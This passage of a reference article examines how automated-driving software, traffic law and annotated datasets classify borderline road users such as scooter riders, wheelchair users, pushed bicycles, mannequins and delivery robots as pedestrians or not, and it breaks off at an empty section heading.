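# Borderline road users and the definition of a pedestrian in automated driving

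## What a driving system does with the label "pedestrian"

An automated vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver for all or part of a journey. Its software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) to sort what it finds on the road into classes such as car, bicycle and pedestrian. Much of what the vehicle does next depends on the class. Most people on the street fit one class easily, but some do not. A borderline case is something on or near the road that reasonable definitions of "pedestrian" would classify differently, or that detectors often misclassify.

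Several borderline cases can appear at one street corner. Suppose an automated car is approaching a crossing in a shopping street. A woman is pushing a bicycle over the crossing. A man on an electric scooter waits at the kerb with one foot on the ground. Behind him a dressed mannequin stands in a shop window, and a bus passes with a life-size runner printed on its side. At the next junction, a police officer is waving cars through in place of a broken traffic light. The car's software has to label each of these many times a second, using a list its developers wrote in advance, whereas a human driver would rarely consider which of them are pedestrians.

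### Detection and classification

Mannion's *Vulnerable road user detection* (2019) divides object detection into two tasks: localisation, which finds where an object is, and classification, which assigns it to a category. The categories come from a class scheme, the fixed list of labels that a perception system or dataset can give an object. The scheme in *Avoidance module for static objects*, part of the documentation for the open-source driving system Autoware, has eight labels: car, truck, bus, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian and unknown. None of them fits the man on the scooter, so a system using such a scheme has to label him a pedestrian, a bicycle, a motorcycle or an unknown object, and every later step uses that label.

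Some developers also use a broader category, the vulnerable road user, which means a person on the road without a vehicle body around them, such as someone walking, cycling or riding a scooter. The woman, the scooter rider and the officer all belong to it. The category matters because vulnerable road users accounted for almost half of the about 1.25 million road deaths in 2013, according to World Health Organization figures cited by Mannion. It is less useful for predicting movement because it groups toddlers with racing cyclists.

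A detector can miss a person who is there (a false negative) or report a person who is not (a false positive). The mannequin and the printed runner can cause false positives. Mannion lists reflections, clothes in shop windows and large advertisements among the usual causes.

False positives can also make a car stop suddenly. Autoware's *Crosswalk* describes this happening when the software mistakes a tree or a pole for a pedestrian just as the car is about to pass. To reduce these stops, the developers offer a setting that makes the software ignore any stationary object that has only just appeared near a crosswalk with a traffic light. But the software would then also ignore a real person who had just come into view and was standing still. No choice of setting entirely avoids this trade-off between false positives and missed pedestrians.

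### Tracking and path prediction

A single detection records an object at one moment. To estimate speed and direction, the software links detections over time into a track, the system's record of one object, including its past positions and speed. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* uses the label when deciding whether a new detection belongs to an existing track, because it checks distance and size against limits that differ by class. It also estimates a speed for objects labelled unknown but, by default, does not pass that speed on to the rest of the system, so the planner does not receive the speed of an unknown object moving into the road.

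Driving software can change an object's label while tracking it, which is called reclassification. A woman pushing a bicycle could easily be reclassified, because from the side the detector may pick up more of the bicycle than of her. Autoware runs a pedestrian model and a bicycle model on the same object simultaneously, so it can switch between them without restarting the track. The test vehicle that killed a woman walking a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 did not maintain a continuous track when an object's label changed.

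Those two models are motion models: the assumptions a system makes about how an object of a given class may move next. Autoware's *Models used in this module* sets out two. One holds speed and turn rate constant. If an object at position (x, y) has speed v, heading ψ and turn rate ω, then after a short time dt the model puts it at

x + v · cos ψ · dt, y + v · sin ψ · dt, with the new heading ψ + ω · dt.

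The other model, called the kinematic bicycle model although developers also use it for cars, tracks a front and a rear wheel. In this model, any sideways speed decays exponentially, so the object moves roughly where its wheels point. A person on foot can violate either model's assumptions within a step by stopping dead or turning on the spot. People are also small and roughly round from above, so their heading is harder to measure than a long vehicle's.

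Path prediction extends the track several seconds ahead, using different rules for different classes. In an earlier version of Autoware's *map_based_prediction*, cars, buses and trucks are predicted to follow the lanes on the map, while people are predicted to go straight ahead unless they are near a crosswalk. Near a crosswalk, the software treats a pedestrian or cyclist who is moving toward it, or has stopped close to it, as intending to cross, and adds a path to the far side. For someone standing still in the road, it adds a path to each side because there is no movement to indicate direction.

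The *Prediction Module* from WATonomous, a student team at the University of Waterloo, makes a similar division. It predicts that pedestrians will keep a constant velocity, with some variation for intent, and that vehicles will follow lanes. For cyclists, it combines the two approaches.

When a driving system labels a scooter rider standing at the kerb a pedestrian, it predicts where he will go tolerably well but is poor at predicting when he will get there. In three seconds, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 4 metres, while a scooter already moving at 20 km/h covers about 17. The error shrinks once the rider sets off and the tracker can measure his speed.

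### Planning: margins, right of way and emergencies

The planner chooses the vehicle's path and speed. When it steers around a stopped object, the label sets how much room it leaves. The defaults in Autoware look like this:

| Label | Minimum side gap | Extra gap where there is room | Padding around the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.5 m | 0.7 m | 0.5 m |
| Motorcycle | 0.5 m | 0.7 m | 0.5 m |
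| Bicycle | 0.3 m | 0.7 m | 0.5 m |
| Car | 0.2 m (0.7 m if parked) | 0.3 m | 0.5 m |
| Unknown | −0.2 m | 0.7 m | 0.1 m |

The software measures the gap from a padded rectangle around the object, so the negative figure for unknown objects lets the planned path cut slightly into that rectangle. A parked car has a larger minimum gap than a pedestrian because a door may open, but where the road is wide enough, the pedestrian gets a larger total gap of 1.2 metres, compared with 1.0 for the car. Before moving out, the planner also checks its new path against other nearby road users, but by default this check excludes unknown objects. A person whom the system detects but cannot classify therefore gets much less protection than one it labels correctly. As a partial remedy, the software treats an object that has been "unknown" for less than two seconds as probably something else.

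These are defaults, and whoever installs the software can change them. Autoware describes a university campus so crowded that the team did not want the car to swerve around people, so they changed one setting, for pedestrians, from true to false. Passing speed is also adjustable. Autoware's *Obstacle Slow Down* allows different values for pedestrians, bicycles and cars, and separate values for each depending on whether it is moving or stationary.

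Right of way depends on the label even more directly. Autoware has separate on-off settings for yielding to pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles and unknown objects at a crosswalk. If the relevant setting is on, the software compares how long the car and the other party each need to reach the point where their paths meet. With the example margins in the documentation, the car stops unless it will get there more than 4 seconds before the other party or more than 13 seconds after. A car 3 seconds from the meeting point would therefore stop for a woman 6 seconds from it, although on these figures it would pass before she arrived.

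A driving system can stop the car even for a pedestrian who isn't moving. In an exercise from Autoware's *Driving through a crosswalk*, the user places a motionless simulated pedestrian on a crosswalk without a traffic light, away from the car's path. The car slows down, stops once, waits a few seconds and drives on. If someone put the shop mannequin on the crosswalk and the detector labelled it a pedestrian, the car would presumably do the same.

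Autoware's ordinary stopping function was not designed for sudden hard braking, so it cancels a stop that would need braking beyond a set limit. In many cars, automatic emergency braking handles such stops. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, adopted a standard that requires it on light vehicles. According to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*, the system must brake at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead but only up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. Between those speeds, the obstacle's class determines whether the standard requires braking. The standard may never apply in this form. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes carmakers as still uncertain in April 2026 about whether and when it would take effect.

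Some recent driving models go from sensor data to steering without assigning explicit classes. These models cannot mislabel a pedestrian, but their developers still have to choose which people to test them on.

### Writing down what the software must detect

Developers who want to check any of this need a perception requirement, which is a written, checkable statement of what the sensing software must detect, how it must label it and how reliably. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) derives such requirements from a rule for the whole car, which must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. At 50 metres, the detector must identify pedestrians on the crossing or within a metre of it. It may miss each of them in no more than one frame in five, and must place them within 50 centimetres of their true position.

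An occasional miss does no harm, because the camera takes 30 images a second and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. The 50-metre figure is based on a car travelling at 60 km/h and slowing by about 20 km/h each second. It is generous, since at that steady rate the car would stop in three seconds and about 25 metres.

The word "pedestrian" is harder to define than the distances. Gauerhof and colleagues also require correct labels for every pedestrian in the training images. Nobody can check this without first deciding whether the man on the scooter is a pedestrian. Two teams could give opposite answers and both meet the requirement, but their cars would treat him differently.

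The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though no component has failed. A triggering condition is a circumstance that makes a system behave hazardously in this way, and a bicycle frame that hides a woman's legs could be one. The circumstance does harm only in combination with a weakness in the system's specification or performance. Requirements that never mention scooter riders are a weakness of specification, while a detector that misses one in three scooter riders despite a requirement to detect them has a weakness of performance. More training images may cure poor performance, but they cannot settle a question that the specification left open.

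### Three questions in one label

A driving system therefore uses the label "pedestrian" to answer three questions, which are this reference's own way of sorting the cases: whether a living person is there who could be hurt, how the object might move, and whether the vehicle must yield to it or obey it. A woman walking over a crossing with nothing in her hands could be hurt, may go in any direction at walking pace, and must be given way. Most borderline cases match some of these answers but not others.

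A scooter rider is as easy to injure as someone on foot and may stand just as upright, but he can leave the kerb several times faster. A system that labels him a pedestrian accounts for his vulnerability but predicts his motion poorly. Labelling him a bicycle improves the prediction but, under Autoware's defaults, reduces the minimum gap between him and the vehicle by 20 centimetres.

A delivery robot rolling over the same crossing at walking pace would present the opposite problem. The pedestrian motion model may suit it well, but there is nobody inside to hurt. This matters most in an emergency, when hard braking puts the car's own passengers and the traffic behind at some risk. Most people would accept that risk to save a child, but far fewer would for a parcel. The mannequin in the window and the runner pictured on the bus are simpler in principle, since any human observer can see that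 nobody is there, and they are borderline because detectors mistake them for people.

The police officer is a person on foot and moves like one, so the first two answers are the same as for any other pedestrian. But when he waves the car forward, it should not wait for him to get out of the way, as it would for someone else on foot. Mannion distinguishes a cyclist's gestures, which are advisory, from those of an officer or construction worker directing traffic, which a vehicle must obey. Clothing does not reliably show who has this authority. Uniforms vary between countries, and many people with no authority over traffic wear high-visibility jackets, so a car that relied on the jacket would eventually mistake someone hailing a taxi for an officer directing traffic.

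## How traffic law defines a pedestrian

Courts and legislatures were deciding when a car must give way to someone long before anyone built an automated car. People have long crossed roads with prams, handcarts and bicycles, and after a collision somebody had to decide whether the person pushing the handcart was a pedestrian. The answers differ from place to place, largely because each depends on the purpose of the rule being applied.

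### A person on foot, with additions

Arizona, where the Tempe crash happened, defines a pedestrian as "any person afoot" in the State Legislature's *28-101. Definitions*. The definition also covers people in manual or motorised wheelchairs and people on self-balancing devices, such as a Segway, that go no faster than 15 mph.

Arizona's definition of a pedestrian also excludes anyone using a manual wheelchair that qualifies as a bicycle. The state defines a bicycle as a human-powered device with either two wheels in line or three wheels on the ground, at least one of them more than 16 inches across. An ordinary wheelchair has four wheels, so its user remains a pedestrian. A racing wheelchair usually has three, and the bicycle definition specifically includes racing wheelchairs, so an athlete training in one on the road has the same legal status as a cyclist.

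The definition does not mention people walking bicycles, but it covers them because they are afoot. The state's cycling rules, as quoted in Arizona Bike Law Blog's *Title 28* (2019), lead to the same result because they give a driver's rights and duties to a person "riding a bicycle" on the road. A woman who gets off and pushes her bicycle is no longer riding, so she becomes a pedestrian until she remounts, although a camera would show the same woman and bicycle throughout.

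Much of the world bases its traffic rules on the Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), which defines a driver, a cycle and a moped but not a pedestrian. Its definition of a driver includes anyone guiding cattle, flocks or pack animals along a road. A farmer walking behind cows is therefore a driver under the treaty, even though a detector would be correct to classify the farmer as a person on foot.

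A group of European countries filled the gap in 1971 with a supplementary agreement. The text, in Tractatenblad's *European Agreement supplementing the Convention on Road Traffic* (1974), requires countries to treat the following people as pedestrians:

- anyone pushing or pulling a pram, a wheelchair or another small vehicle without an engine
- anyone pushing a cycle or a moped
- disabled people in wheelchairs that they propel themselves or that move at walking pace.

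The English wording of the last item is ambiguous about who propels the chair, but the French text, which has equal authority, specifies the person sitting in it. Someone turning the wheels by hand therefore counts as a pedestrian at any speed, while someone in a powered chair counts only at walking pace, for which the agreement gives no figure. As the agreement is worded, someone whose powered chair speeds up halfway over a crossing could cease to be a pedestrian. Arizona sets no such speed condition for wheelchairs.

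The list is also dated. It covers a person pushing a moped, but any "other small vehicle" must have no engine, so it leaves out a person walking beside an electric scooter. That person would presumably count as a pedestrian anyway because they are on foot.

### How courts have handled borderline cases

The leading English decision on pushed bicycles is *Crank v Brooks* (1980). A commenter on the cycling site road.cc reproduced the law report. In March 1978, a woman in Elworth, Cheshire, cycled to the post office, then pushed her bicycle on to a zebra crossing, meaning to ride home from the other side. A car hit her on the crossing. The police charged the driver with failing to give precedence to a "foot passenger", the term in the crossing regulations. The local magistrates dismissed the charge because they thought a cyclist could not become a foot passenger at will.

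The High Court disagreed. Lord Justice Waller reasoned that she had started from the pavement on her feet and had kept both feet on the ground, so the bicycle in her hands made no difference. He added, though it was not needed to decide the case, that she would not have been a foot passenger if she had put one foot on a pedal and pushed herself along.

A minister's written answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 25 July 1991 vol 195 c742W* (1991) followed the same division. Drivers had to give precedence to people pushing bicycles on a pedestrian crossing. No specific rule applied to cyclists who had not dismounted, and they and drivers owed each other the same consideration as anywhere else on the road.

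The California Court of Appeal had earlier taken a more generous view of scooting in *Jermane v. Forfar*, which arose from an accident in 1948. A car hit a boy who was crossing a street face down on a four-wheeled scooter, pushing with one foot. California's Vehicle Code did not then define "pedestrian", and the trial judge told the jury that the boy was not in the legal position of one. The appeal court reversed the judgment.

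The court first looked at earlier decisions in which judges in several states had held that people remained pedestrians while pushing carts, prams, bicycles or a lawn mower. Other judges had held that people on roller skates were pedestrians too. One New Jersey court had extended the word to people on stilts or crutches and to people without feet who moved in a chair. A Michigan court, interpreting a law about people "walking" in the highway, noted that the law existed to protect life and asked whether anyone could suppose that it excluded a crawling baby.

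The judges also relied on the structure of the code, which gave rights and duties to drivers, riders and pedestrians. A device moved by human power was not a vehicle in California, so the boy was not driving one. If he was not a pedestrian either, he would have had no right to cross and no duty to look first, and the judges did not believe the legislature had meant that.

A passenger in a car is not a pedestrian, because someone else controls their movement. A road worker is not a pedestrian either, because they are not using the road to travel. Someone sledging downhill at 15 to 25 mph might well be driving a vehicle, since gravity rather than muscle moves the sled.

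An Ohio court had already reached the opposite result for someone riding a coaster wagon and pushing with one foot. The local ordinance defined a vehicle as almost anything on wheels. Although the two riders moved in much the same way, the definition of "vehicle" determined which of them was a pedestrian.

California has since added a definition to its code. FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, current to January 2025, defines a pedestrian as a person on foot, on a self-balancing device, or on any human-powered conveyance other than a bicycle. The definition also includes people who use a powered wheelchair or a motorised tricycle or quadricycle because a disability prevents them from getting about otherwise. The boy on the scooter would plainly be a pedestrian under this definition.

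The difficulty is now in defining "bicycle". In California, according to FindLaw, a bicycle is a device that its rider drives through a belt, chain or gears, and electric bicycles count too. A child's tricycle with pedals fixed directly to the front wheel has none of these, so its rider appears to be a pedestrian. An adult tricycle with a chain is a bicycle. Plaintiff Magazine, discussing who has the right of way in a crosswalk, calls tricycles and unicycles "problematic" for this reason. Whether a driver has to yield to a tricyclist therefore depends on the tricycle's drivetrain, which is hard to see from across the street.

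### Electric scooters

Electric scooters became common after most of these definitions were in place. Before 2019, Arizona law had no category for them. Arizona Bike Law Blog's *What is an e-scooter?* (2019) explains that their wheels were too small for them to count as bicycles, and that they lacked the seat required of a motorcycle. In 2019 the legislature created the category "electric standup scooter" and gave riders the rights and duties of cyclists.

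The new category, still in the state's definitions in 2026, covers scooters powered by a motor "or human power, or both". Read literally, this wording includes a child's kick scooter, and the blog raises the question of whether legislators intended that. Scooters under 30 pounds that cannot exceed 10 mph belong to a separate class, which the provision on cyclists' rights does not mention.

An electric scooter is not human-powered, so California does not count its rider as a pedestrian unless the disability provision applies. Michigan Legislature's *257.39 "Pedestrian" defined* (1949), as amended in 2018, covers any person on foot and anyone with a mobility disability who uses a power-driven mobility device. This excludes an ordinary scooter rider but might include a disabled person who relies on the same scooter to get around, depending on whether the scooter counts as such a device.

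| State | Person pushing a bicycle | Child on a kick scooter | Adult on an electric scooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Pedestrian | Cyclist's rights, read literally, if the scooter can exceed 10 mph | Cyclist's rights |
| California | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Not a pedestrian |
| Michigan | Pedestrian | Unclear | Not a pedestrian, with a possible exception for disability |

Only the first column is the same throughout. The scooter rider's legal status also looks odd compared with that of someone on a self-balancing device, who is a pedestrian in both Arizona and California. Both riders stand on a small electric platform and may be travelling at 15 mph. In Arizona, the legal difference depends on whether the device balances itself and how its wheels are arranged.

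Cities add their own rules. In 2019 Phoenix banned electric scooters from its sidewalks, while neighbouring Tempe allowed them on sidewalks along roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or more and no available bicycle lane. The Phoenix ordinance defined a scooter as a device that could go no faster than 15 mph, while the state's definition allowed up to 20 mph. According to the blog, one popular model was rated at 19 mph, so it met the state definition but not the city's.

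### Delivery robots as legal pedestrians

Some American states give delivery robots pedestrian status. Under Code of Virginia's *§ 46.2-908.1:1. Personal delivery devices*, a delivery robot on a sidewalk or crosswalk has all the rights and responsibilities of a pedestrian in the same circumstances. It may travel there at up to 10 mph, more than three times walking pace. A car approaching a Virginia crosswalk must therefore give the robot the same priority as a person.

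Pennsylvania's vehicle code classifies delivery robots as pedestrians, according to *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, the state transport department (PennDOT)'s guidance for operators. The robots can weigh up to 550 pounds unloaded and travel at 25 mph on a road or its shoulder. Although they count as pedestrians, they must yield to everyone on foot and to cyclists in pedestrian areas.

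In a 2018 law, Arizona gave robots the same "rights and duties" as pedestrians, but it later withdrew this equal status. The law's sponsor, Kelly Townsend, told FOX 10 Phoenix that people shouldn't think of the robot "as a human with rights" and that the status was a way to make robots obey the law.

The 2018 law expired in 2020. Its replacement, Arizona State Legislature's *28-1224. Operation requirements*, still requires robots to follow the rules for pedestrians but no longer gives them priority. They must yield to all other traffic, including pedestrians, so a robot that reaches a crosswalk at the same time as a car has to wait.

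Arizona gives delivery robots the duties of pedestrians, who must face oncoming traffic when walking along a road without a sidewalk. Arizona Bike Law Blog's *Personal delivery device* (2025) points out that a robot following this rule would drive head-on toward cyclists at up to 20 mph. Pennsylvania avoids this by requiring robots to travel with the traffic.

Arizona also has a separate category for small cargo carriers that follow their owner, normally within 25 feet. Arizona State Legislature's *28-908. Persons in wheelchairs or on electric personal assistive mobility devices* gives pedestrian rights and duties to the carrier's human operator. Two similar wheeled devices crossing the same street could therefore have different legal positions, depending on whether an owner was walking nearby.

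These legislatures wanted robots on sidewalks and needed rules for them, and rules for pedestrians already existed. They were not deciding whether a robot resembles a person or can be hurt. A developer who followed Virginia's approach and labelled robots "pedestrian" in a class scheme would get crosswalk priority right but lose the distinction between a robot and a person in an emergency.

### Crash reports and statistics

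Crash-reporting rules classify road users differently from traffic law. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. If such a system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, and a vehicle in the crash struck a vulnerable road user, the company must report it within five days, even if nobody was injured.

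For this purpose, everyone is a vulnerable road user except the occupants of motor vehicles with four or more wheels. Pedestrians, wheelchair users, cyclists and scooter riders all qualify, so no one has to tell them apart. Motorcyclists qualify too, and the definition expressly includes people on tractors. It also covers the driver of an enclosed three-wheeled car with a roll cage, who is much better protected than most people would expect a vulnerable road user to be.

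The breadth suits an early-warning system, since an unnecessary report does less harm than a missed defect. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form and disclosed plans to make it a permanent regulation.

The order covers persons, so a delivery robot does not count as a vulnerable road user, even in Virginia, where a robot on a crosswalk is legally a pedestrian. If an automated car hit one there, nobody was hurt and the car could drive away, its operator would normally report the crash as property damage, on the slower monthly schedule.

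Crash statistics can use much coarser categories. *What is an e-scooter?* reported in 2019 that Arizona's standard crash form had four types of person: driver, passenger, pedalcyclist and pedestrian. The blog inferred that scooter riders were recorded as drivers, as riders of motorised bicycles already were. If that is right, a scooter rider hit by an automated car in Phoenix had a cyclist's rights, appeared in the state's figures as a driver, and counted as a vulnerable road user in the federal report. A developer could not tell from the state's person types how often cars hit scooter riders.

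### What a perception requirement can take from the law

A legal definition can establish which road users a car has a duty to, often in words that a developer can use directly as a requirement. "On a zebra crossing, give way to a person pushing a bicycle" is clear enough to test. Arizona's rule that robots must yield is also clear enough, although a cautious developer might make the car stop for them anyway. The law can also override the usual priorities, for example when an official is directing traffic.

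Traffic law gives much less help in recognising who is a pedestrian. Legal tests often depend on facts that a car's sensors cannot observe, such as whether a person has a disability or how much a scooter weighs. Even the English test for someone pushing a bicycle, which depends only on where the person's feet are and whether they started on the pavement, may be too hard for a camera to apply at 50 metres with the frame in front of the person's legs. The English courts had witnesses and still took 26 months from the collision to settle the point.

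Legal status also doesn't predict movement. The New Jersey court put a person on roller skates and a person on crutches in the same class, which makes sense for deciding who has priority but is of very little use for estimating where each will be in three seconds. The speeds and turning behaviour in a requirement therefore have to come from another source.

Keeping legal status separate from the detector's labels also makes it easier to handle differences and changes in state law. If the detector reports what is physically there, such as a person standing on a scooter, separate software can look up the car's legal duties toward that person in the state where it is driving. When Arizona changed the legal status of delivery robots in 2020, a developer with such a system could have edited one rule, while a developer who had trained the detector to label robots as pedestrians would have had to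 relabel images and retrain it.

Correctly classifying a road user under traffic law determines only who has priority. A cyclist who rides across an English zebra crossing instead of walking may not have precedence, but an automated car still has to detect the cyclist and brake if they are in its path.

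## How datasets label borderline people

An automated car can brake for a cyclist on a zebra crossing only if its detector reports that somebody is there. Most detectors learn what to report from examples rather than from a definition of "pedestrian". Annotators draw boxes around the objects in thousands of street images and label each box. During training, the detector predicts boxes and labels for the same images, and an algorithm adjusts it to bring its predictions closer to the annotators'.

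A detector will tend to treat scooter riders as pedestrians if the annotators of its training data labelled them that way, and as background if the annotators left them unlabelled. The labelling rules therefore determine how the detector handles borderline cases, even when no one has written a perception requirement. They can also undermine an existing requirement. For example, a team may require its detector to report wheelchair users as pedestrians but train it on a public dataset whose annotators followed another rule.

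### Where the rules come from

*Thinking Like an Annotator* (Chang, Ferroni and colleagues, 2023) describes how labelling rules usually develop. A dataset's organisers write initial instructions, and annotators send back any objects they don't know how to label. The organisers decide each case and add the decision to the instructions. A rule about skateboarders may therefore exist only because an annotator came across one and asked.

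Few teams publish the finished instructions. Chang and colleagues tried to obtain them for three well-known image datasets, COCO, ADE20K and OpenImages, but could not get any of them. Caesar (2020) did release the annotator instructions for the driving dataset *nuScenes* along with the data. Without the instructions, outsiders can mistake a labeling policy for an error. In one dataset, for example, annotators had been told not to label vehicles outside the drivable area, so missing boxes there were deliberate.

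Published labelling rules differ on scooter riders. The labelling company Scale AI offers a "Pedestrian with Object" label that covers people pushing a bicycle or stroller and people on scooters and skateboards (*Private Docs Introduction*). *Mixed Signals* (Luo, 2025) limits pedestrians to people travelling on foot and has a separate class for electric scooters, hoverboards and Segways. *InfraParis* (2023) defines a rider as a person using a device to cover a distance, which includes scooter riders and, read literally, wheelchair users.

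### Five datasets compared

KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe and released in 2012, is the oldest of the five datasets in the table below. It labels people as pedestrian, sitting person or cyclist, according to *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues, 2023), which calls it by far the most widely used dataset in the field.

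*CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) sorts people into four classes by posture. A "pedestrian" is anyone walking, running or standing, and a "rider" is anyone on a bicycle or motorbike. The other two classes are for people sitting and people in unusual postures such as stretching.

*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) gives more detail about what people ride. It sorts riders by six types of vehicle (bicycle, buggy, motorbike, scooter, tricycle and wheelchair) and draws separate boxes around the person and the vehicle.

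nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, has 23 classes, and several of them are for particular kinds of people. The Waymo Open Dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo, has far fewer. According to Waymo's *Perception*, its boxes on lidar data cover vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs.

The table uses two terms from benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare detectors. An ignore region is an area of an image where detections count as neither right nor wrong. A void class is a label in the dataset that the benchmark does not score. Entries marked "probably" or "unclear" are based only on the names and definitions of the classes.

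| | CityPersons | EuroCity Persons | nuScenes label (and benchmark class) | Waymo boxes | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scooter rider | Unclear: pedestrian or rider | Rider, type "scooter" | Personal mobility (void) | Unclear: pedestrian or cyclist | Unclear: pedestrian or cyclist |
| Wheelchair user | Probably sitting person | Rider, type "wheelchair" | Wheelchair (void) | Probably pedestrian | Unclear: pedestrian or sitting person |
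| Person with stroller | Probably pedestrian | Probably pedestrian, with the child as a "buggy" rider | Stroller (void), with the adult probably labelled separately | Probably pedestrian | Probably pedestrian |
| Mannequin | Ignore region | No specific class | No specific class | No specific class | No specific class |
| Poster of a person | Ignore region | Class for depictions and reflections | No specific class | No specific class | No specific class |
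| Reflection of a person | Ignore region | Class for depictions and reflections | No specific class | No specific class | No specific class |
| Police officer | Probably pedestrian | Probably pedestrian | Police officer (pedestrian) | Probably pedestrian | Probably pedestrian |

Datasets disagree most about wheelchair users. CityPersons labels them by posture, as "sitting", while EuroCity Persons labels them by the chair, as "riding". A developer who combined the two datasets would have to relabel one of them first.

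Even a specific label can be ambiguous. The "scooter" label in EuroCity Persons might mean a standing electric scooter or a motor scooter with a seat, and the two move very differently.

The table shows little disagreement about police officers only because hardly any of the labels concern authority. Of the five datasets, just nuScenes separates officers from other people on foot, and its benchmark merges the two groups. A detector could rank first on all five even if it could not tell an officer directing traffic from someone waiting for a bus.

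### What ignore regions do

A benchmark scores a detector by matching its detections to the annotators' boxes. In EuroCity Persons, a detection matches a box if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. Unmatched detections count as false positives and unmatched boxes as false negatives.

These rules do not apply in ignore regions, which mark places where the annotators could not label reliably. Braun and colleagues use them for people less than 20 pixels tall, crowds in which individuals cannot be told apart, and objects that may not belong to the class. The Waymo dataset similarly marks whole areas, such as the far side of a motorway, as "No Label Zones".

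Developers can also use ignore regions during training. A detector learns from examples of both people and background, and the training software picks the background examples from parts of the image without boxes. If it picks one from an unlabelled crowd, the detector learns to treat a group of people as background. When Zhang and colleagues kept their software from sampling such areas in an older dataset, the detector's average miss rate fell from 12.70% to 11.37%.

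The CityPersons annotators also searched each image for "fake humans", such as posters, statues, mannequins and reflections, and marked them as ignore regions. The benchmark therefore does not penalize a detector for reporting a mannequin as a person, and training does not teach the detector to tell the two apart. As a result, the benchmark cannot measure how often a car using the detector would brake for a mannequin in a shop window.

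Braun and colleagues were stricter. They put depictions and reflections in a separate class but still counted any pedestrian detected there as a false positive, because of how such an error could affect a real car. Depictions and reflections were among the main sources of false positives for their best detector, and the CityPersons rule would not have counted those errors.

The EuroCity Persons benchmark treats anyone sitting, lying down or behind glass as an ignore region. By default, it also ignores confusion between neighbouring classes, such as cyclists and moped riders, but researchers can enforce the distinction.

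### What void classes do

A void class penalizes detectors more than an ignore region does. The benchmark's software removes the boxes of that class before matching, so a correct detection of a person there has nothing to match and counts as a false positive. nuScenes makes an exception for bicycle racks, because annotators did not box the bicycles in them individually, but describes none for wheelchair users.

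Suppose a detector reports three pedestrians in a street: a man walking, a woman in a wheelchair and a runner pictured on the side of a bus. The CityPersons rules count the man as a correct detection and ignore the woman (a seated person) and the runner (a picture), so the detector gets one right out of one counted. The default EuroCity Persons rules also ignore the woman but count the runner as a false positive, so the detector gets one out of two. The nuScenes benchmark counts both the woman and the runner as false positives, so the same output gets one out of three.

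If the detector missed the woman completely, its pedestrian score would not fall on any of the three datasets. A detector that never found a wheelchair user could in principle get a perfect pedestrian score on all of them.

The effect of a void class on training depends on which classes developers load. If they load only the benchmark's classes, the woman stays in the picture without a box, and the detector may learn to treat her as background. This may not do much harm, since there are only a few hundred such examples and more than 200,000 boxes of adults who look much the same from the waist up.

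The original labels are still in the dataset, so developers can train on wheelchair users as pedestrians with only a small change to the code. But the benchmark would then count the extra correct detections as errors, so a team competing for a high score has a reason not to make the change.

### The nuScenes counts

The nuScenes labels for people look careful at first. In the full class names, wheelchair users are "human.pedestrian.wheelchair", and the names for strollers and personal mobility begin in the same way. The dataset's own naming therefore places all three among pedestrians. The supplement to *nuScenes* then maps all three to void, for tracking as well as detection. *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card that summarises the collection, gives the number of boxes:

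| nuScenes class | Boxes | Benchmark class |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | Pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | Pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | Pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | Void |
| Police officer | 727 | Pedestrian |
| Wheelchair | 503 | Void |
| Personal mobility | 395 | Void |

According to the supplement, the team merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 boxes because some classes had only a handful of annotations. This left ten classes. A sound argument for removing rare classes is that the main nuScenes score is an average over classes, so a wheelchair class would have counted as much as the car class despite being based on very few people.

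But the threshold does not explain the choice of classes. Children, construction workers and police officers also fall below 10,000, and the team kept them by merging them into "pedestrian". It could have done the same with wheelchair users. The choice depended on which classes the team considered similar, and the supplement does not explain why a police officer is similar to an adult pedestrian but an adult in a wheelchair is not. One possible reason is that people on wheels differ in shape and movement from people on foot, so including them could make the class less distinct.

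The counts also overstate how many people the dataset contains, because the same person gets a new box in each labelled frame. Each nuScenes scene lasts 20 seconds and has two labelled frames per second, so someone who stays in view throughout receives about 40 boxes. At that rate, the 503 wheelchair boxes could come from as few as 13 people and the 395 personal-mobility boxes from as few as 10. The true numbers are probably higher, since many people are in view for only part of a scene. Developers have to divide these few people between training and testing.

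The images in CityPersons, by contrast, are so far apart in time that Zhang and colleagues count every person as unique, which gives 19,654 people in the training images alone.

*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators followed each object through a scene as a single track, and that the team's checks assumed the object's class never changed. When a cyclist gets off and walks, the bicycle's attribute can change from "with rider" to "without rider", but the person on foot presumably needs a new track. The labels therefore give developers no examples of a single track that correctly changes from cyclist to pedestrian.

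The same team later released nuImages, a companion set of 93,000 labelled still images, chosen partly to include more rare objects. Wheelchairs were still scarce. Chang and colleagues list 33 images with a wheelchair, compared with 40,241 with an adult pedestrian. *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2023) used nuImages to test how well detectors learn a class from 5, 10 or 30 examples. The 18 classes in the test include strollers and police officers but not wheelchairs. With only 33 wheelchair images, using 30 examples for training would have left almost nothing to test on.

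### Relabelling 90,000 people

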